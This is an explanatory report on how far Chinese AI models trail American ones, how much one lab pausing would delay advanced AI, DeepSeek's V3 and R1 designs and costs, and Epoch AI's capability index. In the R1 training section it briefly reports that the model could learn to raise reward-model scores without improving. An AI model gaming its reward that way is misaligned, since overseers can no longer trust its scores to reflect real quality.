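# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and how much one developer changes when advanced AI arrives

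## What a gap in months means, and what it means for one developer to change the timing

A small number of companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and observers usually state the gap between the two countries in months. Less attention goes to how much later a given kind of AI would arrive if one of those companies stopped working on it. When asked why they keep building a technology they consider dangerous, AI developers often answer that if they stopped, a rival would build it soon afterwards. Both the gap and the delay are relevant to that argument.

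### The models and their makers

The models in this report are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date, so it can fall well behind the frontier within months. The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Their main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). People in the field call all of these developers "labs", including those that belong to very large companies.

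The leading American labs keep their best models closed, which means customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Chinese labs have released many of theirs as open-weight models, so anyone can download the parameters, the numbers set by training, and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies, though it could switch off a closed model. Because so many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, people tend to confuse the gap between Chinese and American models with the gap between open-weight and closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In a separate comparison, which covers only the period since January 2026, it puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones.

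All such figures start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and an index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The size of the gap depends heavily on which benchmarks are used, because a model can match the leader at writing software and trail it badly in mathematics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. For roughly the same period, The Decoder reported that the US government's testing center had matched DeepSeek's V4 to an American model eight months older.

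### The argument and its premises

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that even if every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them otherwise. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own existence. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, the company calls its work a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

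People who argue that one company's stopping would change nothing often also argue that stopping would put that company at a disadvantage. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard case in game theory where two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Fortune (2026) reported experts as saying that a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. Harm to the company doesn't show that stopping would change nothing, because a lab might lose its whole business by stopping and still delay the technology by a year.

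The second claim depends on three factual premises, each of which can be measured, at least in principle: the rival is close behind, it can keep its pace without the leader, and the leader's own work isn't speeding the rival up.

Most published numbers measure how closely Chinese models trail American ones. A small gap alone is weak evidence about how much one developer changes when advanced AI arrives, because the follower may be keeping up only by building on the leader's work.

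Whether the rival could keep its pace alone depends on where its progress comes from. A follower knows which approaches have already worked. It may also train its models on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other states can distil American models or steal them. A rival that gets much of its progress by copying is hard to outpace while the leader keeps working, but it would have less to copy if the leader stopped. Anthropic, writing about competition with China, urges the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, and Amodei's January essay proposes to slow authoritarian states for a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make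 chips. Both proposals assume that American actions can affect the speed of Chinese progress.

The last premise is that a leading lab speeds up its competitors. A striking product shows them that something can be done, and it attracts money to everyone who might do it next. In discussing why being the leading company helps safety, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field," though the essay still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. If a lab has sped up its competitors, we can't tell from where they are today where they would have been without it.

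### Backward and forward

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two meanings of "behind". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

On an invented index, the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 88, and both gain 2 points a month. After a year the leader is at 124 and the follower at 112. The leader reached 112 in month 6, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower will reach 124 in month 18, so the forward-looking gap is also six months.

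Now let the follower run short of chips in month 12 and gain only 1 point a month from then on. The past is the same as before, and the backward-looking gap is still six months. But the follower now needs a full year to climb from 112 to 124. If it sped up to 3 points a month instead, it would need four months. The arithmetic is a pair of divisions:

- backward-looking gap = difference in points ÷ the leader's monthly gain (12 ÷ 2 = 6)
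- forward-looking gap = difference in points ÷ the follower's monthly gain (12 ÷ 1 = 12, or 12 ÷ 3 = 4)

For straight lines, the two gaps are equal only if both developers climb at the same steady rate. Curves that bend can also give equal gaps, but only if the follower retraces the leader's path at the same pace, so that its curve is a copy of the leader's moved to the right. The first division also means that a gap in months can shrink when the leader speeds up, even if the follower gets no closer in capability. If the leader had been gaining 4 points a month, the same 12 points would have been a three-month gap.

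People who quote a gap nearly always mean the backward-looking one, because both of its dates lie in the past. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and as scaling01 notes, it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI helps AI research. But the claim that a rival would build the technology soon afterwards is about the future, so it should be judged by the forward-looking gap. The two gaps can differ substantially. For the Chinese frontier of July 2026, scaling01 estimated about five months looking backward, and about nine to eleven months looking forward to a Chinese match for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

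Real progress is also less smooth than these lines, since labs release a model every few weeks or months and nothing visible happens in between. Suppose the leader in the example released a model scoring 108 in month 4 and one scoring 116 in month 8, and the follower's new model scores 112 in month 12. No American model scored exactly 112, so the gap is eight months counting from the weaker model and four counting from the stronger one. An analyst can report that range, or can fit a smooth trend to each side's releases and measure the distance between the trends. Fitted trends hide sudden changes of pace, because a model that broke with the past would at first look like a point slightly off the line. scaling01 admits this but prefers fitted trends because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing.

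### One lab, one country, everyone

Counterfactual delay is how much later a capability would arrive if one developer had not done a given piece of work. If the capability arrives in month 20 and would have arrived in month 22 without that work, the delay is two months. Nobody can observe the second date, so it has to be estimated, either from a model of how research progresses or from a judgment about who else was on the way to the same result.

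The delay in AI's arrival also differs from the length of a developer's pause. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks while other research continued. Eli Lifland (2026) modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, and said this was probably a slight underestimate.

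The US–China gap starts to matter only once every American lab has stopped, though people often mistake it for the delay from one lab stopping. If Anthropic stopped, the next in line would probably be OpenAI or Google, and OpenAI has been very close. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol thirty days apart in the summer of 2026, and scaling01 found them on basically the same trajectory on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

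The invented index can show the difference. Suppose the capability that people worry about is at 140 points, and the leading American lab would reach it in month 20. A second American lab is 4 points behind and improving at the same rate, and the follower from the earlier example is a Chinese lab. Now suppose one of these three labs stops in month 12.

| Who stops | Who gets there first instead | When | Delay |
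|---|---|---|---|
| The leading American lab | The second American lab | Month 22 | 2 months |
| All American labs | The Chinese lab | Month 26 at its old pace, month 40 at half that pace | 6 or 20 months |
| Everyone | Nobody, until work resumes | Month 20 plus the length of the stop | The length of the stop |

The table assumes that the remaining developers neither gain nor lose from the others' absence. They might hire the idle lab's researchers and win its customers, which would shorten the delay, or lose access to its ideas, which would lengthen it. The second row also shows why a single gap figure isn't enough to estimate the delay from an all-American stop. At half the leader's pace, the Chinese lab is where the leader was 6 months ago but needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level. It would take 20 months longer to reach 140 than the leader would have, because that target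 is well beyond the leader's current level.

Whether such delays amount to "nothing" depends on what people could do with them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that if labs had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. According to Parrack, the American lead in research is a few months, but the advantage in computing power is worth several years, and a country with about nine times its rival's computing power can give up some of its research lead and win it back.

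The last row requires an agreement that does not exist. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, quoted in Lawfare, include participation by "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" and a way for each lab to verify that the others have stopped. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. No lab paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

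One lab's decision can also change which row applies. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause in which a frontier lab stops training, moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if the other labs do not follow. If they never follow, the result is the small delay in the first row. If they do, the delay could be many times larger, which a measurement of how far behind they are would not have predicted. Predicting the delay therefore requires estimating how likely the other labs are to follow, which benchmarks don't measure.

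### Release and completion

Measuring a gap or a delay requires dates, and the date outsiders can see is a model's public release. Labs finish models earlier, sometimes much earlier. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but employees had access six weeks before, from February 24, though perhaps not to exactly the same version, according to company documentation cited by scaling01. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, so a comparison of release dates would miss that model.

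If American and Chinese labs wait equally long to release a finished model, the gap between their releases equals the gap between their finished models. But if an American lab waits three months and a Chinese lab waits one, a six-month gap between releases means an eight-month gap between finished models. scaling01 thinks American labs do wait longer, and guesses that more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month. scaling01 also suspects, as an inference from outside the companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July 2026 because the legal position was unclear.

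Which date to use depends on the question. For copying and distillation, it is the release date, because a competitor can't query a model before it has access. The developer's own staff can use a model to work on its successor as soon as it is finished, so for them all the months between completion and release count too.

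## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases of December 2024 and January 2025

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released a general-purpose language model called V3 in late December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a version of V3 trained to work through hard problems step by step. R1 attracted a great deal of public attention, and the share price of the American chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%.

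At least some people who followed the field closely had thought Chinese developers were much further behind. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, published the day DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024, says its author had thought Chinese companies were "at least a year behind the frontier" and no longer knew what to think. It adds that Chinese companies tend to tune their models to benchmarks more than the leading Western ones do, though DeepSeek had little history of this. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and many people took the V3 and R1 releases as evidence of whether that policy was working.

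### How V3 works

V3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. DeepSeek's engineers changed the standard design of both parts and used a nonstandard number format for most of the arithmetic.

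In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B works this way, so each token passes through all 405 billion. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, about an eighteenth, as the outside researchers behind *Assembly of Experts* (2025) also calculate. The saving comes from a mixture of experts. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward network with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256:

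1. The router gives each expert *i* a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the token.
2. It adds a correction *b*ᵢ to each score and selects the 8 experts with the highest totals.
3. The layer adds up the outputs of those 8 experts, each weighted by its *s*ᵢ divided by the sum of the 8 scores, and then adds the output of the expert that processes everything.

The correction is needed because routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others untrained and some chips idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead lowers *b*ᵢ slightly after each training step if expert *i* received too many tokens, and raises it if the expert received too few. The correction affects which experts run but not how much their outputs count. Running only some experts for each token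 saves computation but not memory, which must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek also compressed the attention memory. As a transformer generates text, it stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. Storing these in full would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, a total of 576, or about 57 times fewer. When the model needs the keys and values, it projects the compressed vector back up to full size. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, includes this step in its model of DeepSeek's running speed. The main benefit of the compression is that the model is cheaper to use, especially with long documents.

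The last big saving came from low-precision training. Developers commonly stored the numbers used in training in 16 bits. DeepSeek ran most of the heavy multiplications in 8 bits, which in theory doubles their speed and also saves memory. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so a single very large number can force the rest to be rounded badly. DeepSeek's engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group. They kept sensitive parts, such as the router and the attention calculation, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit version. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), nobody had previously shown that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model.

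### The $5.6 million figure

The best-known number from these releases is the cost of training V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which American companies could sell to China until October 2023.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
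| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (instructions and preferences) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The first row is 14.8 trillion tokens times the 180,000 chip-hours DeepSeek needed per trillion. On its cluster of 2,048 chips, that comes to about 54 days.

DeepSeek said the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out salaries and counts a notional rent for the hardware instead of its purchase price. Press reports said DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, which Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, valued at around $1 billion. At that price, roughly $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million, although DeepSeek could keep using them for other work. The 5,000 hours of post-training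 apparently also exclude the hours spent training an internal version of R1, whose answers DeepSeek used to help train V3.

Much of the early coverage compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend, but the first figure covers one training run and the second a company's whole budget. A closer comparison is the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei put at "a few $10M's".

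### Training R1 on answers a program can check

R1 is a reasoning model, a type that OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Before answering, these models write out a long chain of reasoning in which they can test an approach and drop it. DeepSeek produced this behavior mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

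The method requires a way to tell which answers are correct, so DeepSeek chose questions whose answers a program could check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because it found them too hard to check.

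In a first experiment, R1-Zero, the researchers started from the V3 base model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training program compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. (This ignores a second reward, for laying out the answer in the required format.) Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more. Training adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, but limits how far a single update can go. DeepSeek calls this technique group relative policy optimization. It doesn't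 need the second model, usually about as large as the first, that an older method uses to predict how well each answer will turn out.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked and revised its work more often. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its reasoning early on but became frequent after step 8,000 of 10,400. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that the base model already had much of this ability, having seen a great deal of mathematics and code, and that reinforcement learning brought it out. A developer without a strong base model could not have expected the same result.

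R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the team went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The team used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, added 200,000 on writing and other subjects, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by other models. The team kept the training on those scores short because R1 could learn to raise its scores without improving.

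A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* on September 17, 2025, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement gave the first cost figure for R1. The team used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus another 5,000 chip hours to create training examples. At $2 per chip hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. A subheading in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of the model at $300,000, but the article adds the roughly $6 million for the base model. The published figures for V3 and R1 total $5.87 million. Both omit preparatory work, which for R1 included experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

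### The lag behind o1

DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview on November 20, 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek claimed that its model matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems. According to a forum post, DeepSeek's model was stronger than o1-preview in mathematics, similar in coding and weaker on other tasks. People could use it only through DeepSeek's website, and the newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* reported a limit of 50 messages a day.

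R1 itself came four months after o1-preview. By then OpenAI had moved on, and DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with the full o1. It made the comparison with a version labeled December 17, only five weeks older than R1. These are some of the scores that DeepSeek published, in percent:

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 (December) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
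| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's benchmark scores from OpenAI's reports. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but trailed it in science and, by a wide margin, in factual recall. The lag in mathematics was therefore between five weeks and four months, depending on which OpenAI model one counts from. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 also trailed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, so the lag there was more than eight months.

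These intervals all run between release dates, not between the dates when the models were finished. DeepSeek used a version of R1 to prepare training data for V3, so it had that version before the end of 2024.

### What people concluded

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that rules meant to slow China's progress might be speeding it up, because they pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of limited computing power. V3's design offers some support. The links between DeepSeek's machines carried less than a third as much data as the links inside each one, and moving data took about as long as computing with it, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own scheduling software to do both at once. But any developer benefits from efficient training, so these methods alone can't show that the export controls led to them.

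Amodei rejected this reading. He had a stake in the question, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks earlier. He argued that if the reports of 50,000 chips were right, DeepSeek's supply was within a factor of two or three of the big American companies', so it was not much more constrained than they were. Some of those chips had reached China before the rules covered them, and others were still legal to sell. He thought the controls were never likely to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that the important question was whether China could get the millions he expected later models to need. This defense is reasonable, but it also means that neither V3 nor R1 could have shown whether the controls would work.

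He also argued that V3 fit the existing trend. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o by an amount worth another factor of two in training cost. V3 would then be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. At $5.6 million for V3, that implies about $45 million for the American models. If Sonnet cost, say, $30 million, V3 cost more than the trend would predict.

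The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei presents as a guess. A 2020 paper by his team estimated 1.68-fold a year, though that figure leaves out hardware improvements and he thinks progress has sped up since. At 1.68-fold a year, the expected saving is only about 3.4-fold, and V3 is well ahead of the trend. Outsiders can't determine whether V3 beat the trend, because Anthropic hasn't published what Sonnet cost.

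Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older", for a good deal less money. He measured the gap between training dates. Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before he wrote, and V3 in November and December 2024. The gap between their release dates is about six months, since Sonnet came out in June 2024. By Amodei's account, V3 had not fully caught up with Sonnet, so the time to match it fully would be longer.

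DeepSeek trailed by seven to ten months with its general model and by two to four months with its reasoning model. Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that nobody had spent much on it, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore join in cheaply. He expected this to end once developers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage. The $294,000 later reported for R1's training fits his account. Because the training cost so little, the interval from o1-preview to R1 is a poor guide to how quickly a follower can copy something expensive.

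A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a repost of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, thought Amodei had passed over the most important result. The commenter quoted the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, which considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1", and asked whether the big labs already knew that reinforcement learning could work without human examples. Depending on the answer, DeepSeek had either rediscovered what American labs privately knew or taught everyone, including its competitors, something new.

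The releases suggest that ideas spread faster than hardware. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. DeepSeek's own method spread after the company published it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Amodei expected American labs to adopt any of V3's efficiency methods they had not already found.

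R1 is mixed evidence for the claim that a rival would soon build whatever one developer declines to build. DeepSeek followed quickly, but only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. However, DeepSeek had already used group relative policy optimization on V3's predecessor, V2, a version of which dates from May 2024, four months before o1-preview. So it might well have reached a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, but the release dates can't show how much longer that would have taken.

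### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 as open-weight models, and R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. Anyone who has the files can count the parameters and see how the experts are arranged. *Assembly of Experts* describes new models built from the parameters of DeepSeek's releases. Testers can also measure the performance of a copy that the developer cannot change.

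Because R1's weights are open, anyone can also rent chips, host the model and measure what it costs to run. At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. That is about 27 times cheaper, but a price also reflects how much profit a company wants, or how much of a loss it will accept. The cost of completing a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* later reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results.

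The cost of training is harder to check. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Over 2.664 million chip hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, a believable speed for an H800, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. But the calculation depends on both the model's size and the number of training tokens, and as Amodei pointed out, outsiders can verify only the size. Total spending is even harder to check because the released files don't record abandoned experiments or salaries.

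DeepSeek has not published its training data. It says that it trained the V3 base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add such answers on purpose. In exchanges with Nature's referees, its researchers also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed the recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. In Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". That is fair for the algorithms, but the missing data also makes the benchmark scores slightly less reliable.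 DeepSeek removed training texts that overlapped with test questions, but concedes that its filter cannot catch paraphrases.

According to its papers, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and R1 on 512, at most about 5% of the 50,000 it reportedly had. That stock reportedly consisted of H100s, H800s and weaker H20s. The export rules had always barred H100s from China, so Amodei concluded that any DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. The size of the stock matters more for DeepSeek's next models than for the two it had released, so V3 and R1 gave outsiders much better evidence about the backward-looking gap than about the forward-looking one.

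## Epoch AI's seven-month average

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 trailed American models by different amounts depending on the test and the models compared. To try to avoid this problem, Epoch AI scores the major models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that scale, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025.

### One scale for many tests

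A single benchmark can only distinguish between models whose ability roughly matches its difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the earliest GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though some were much more capable than others. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common.

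The method they adapted, item response theory, places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. It comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The comparison relies on overlap. If one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one, the results of models that took both show how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

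expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

ARC-AGI, for example, is a reasoning benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.966, and 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.966)) is 0.72, so the model should score 72%. A model at 140 should score about 25%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 59% and 39%. ARC-AGI separates these two models more clearly, but it stops separating models at a lower ECI. Models at 170 and 180 would both score over 99%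 on ARC-AGI, but about 88% and 94% on WeirdML.

Epoch starts with only the benchmark scores, so it has to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the values that came closest to reproducing those scores. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date, developer or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores. CAISI, the US government's testing center, uses a simpler version of the same method.

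The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving the slopes leaves the product of the slope and C − D unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes two points, setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. An ECI of 140 means only that a model is halfway between those two.

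Epoch AI's *FAQ* relates points on the index to the "time horizon" published by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

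### The Chinese gap and the open-weight gap

Epoch AI measured the gap for each day of the period. It took the best Chinese model available that day and worked out how much earlier the leading American model had been no better, treating scores within 1 point as equal. Every model that led the index in this period was American. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The 14-month maximum is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it. Epoch doesn't date the four-month minimum, but it probably comes from January 2025, when R1 scored above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and below the full o1. The gap then widened again, and at the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The range of 4 to 14 months shows how the gap changed over three years, and Epoch gives no margin of error for the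 average.

Epoch has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, each time with a different rule for when a model has caught up. The first analysis, in October 2025, found an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), which its headline rounds down to three. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured the lag again for the year so far in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

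| Comparison | Period | Average lag | The follower has caught up if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months | its score is within 1 point |
| Open-weight and closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | the difference is not statistically significant |
| Open-weight and closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months | it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled datasets |
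| Open-weight and closed, stricter rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months | its best estimate is higher |

The rise from 3.5 months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind, because four months is well inside the first estimate's interval and the rule changed between the two estimates.

The Chinese and open-weight categories overlap heavily, but not completely. Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed, because Alibaba offers it only through its own service. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open-weight. The overlap was smaller in July 2024, when the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By early 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6.

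Llama also helps explain why Epoch found a gap of seven months for Chinese models but 3.5 months for open-weight ones over nearly the same period. Llama is open-weight but not Chinese, so it narrowed only the open-weight gap. Epoch's looser rule also contributed, because it treated models as level when the difference between their scores wasn't statistically significant. Llama counted as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it scored about 128 to Claude's 130 and would still have been behind under the 1-point rule.

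Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* treats the two gaps as one when it reports a claim by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, but they can change independently. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing their parameters, the open-weight gap would start to widen even if Chinese research continued at the same pace. That gap would disappear before any Chinese lab had improved if OpenAI published the parameters of its best model.

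### Why 8 points became four months

Epoch also reports the open-weight gap in points. From January to May 2026 it averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Converting points into months requires the speed of the frontier, which Epoch has put at 14 to 15 points a year:

- 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months
- 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Both results are well above the four months that Epoch AI reports for the same models and dates. Uncertainty about the inputs can't explain the difference. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced by 13 to 18 points a year since 2024, and even the smallest gap divided by the fastest rate is 4.7 months.

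The difference comes mostly from the rule for catching up. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so a model could count as having caught up even if its best estimate was clearly lower. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. That is close to the 6.4 months from the conversion, and rounding and the uneven timing of releases could account for the rest.

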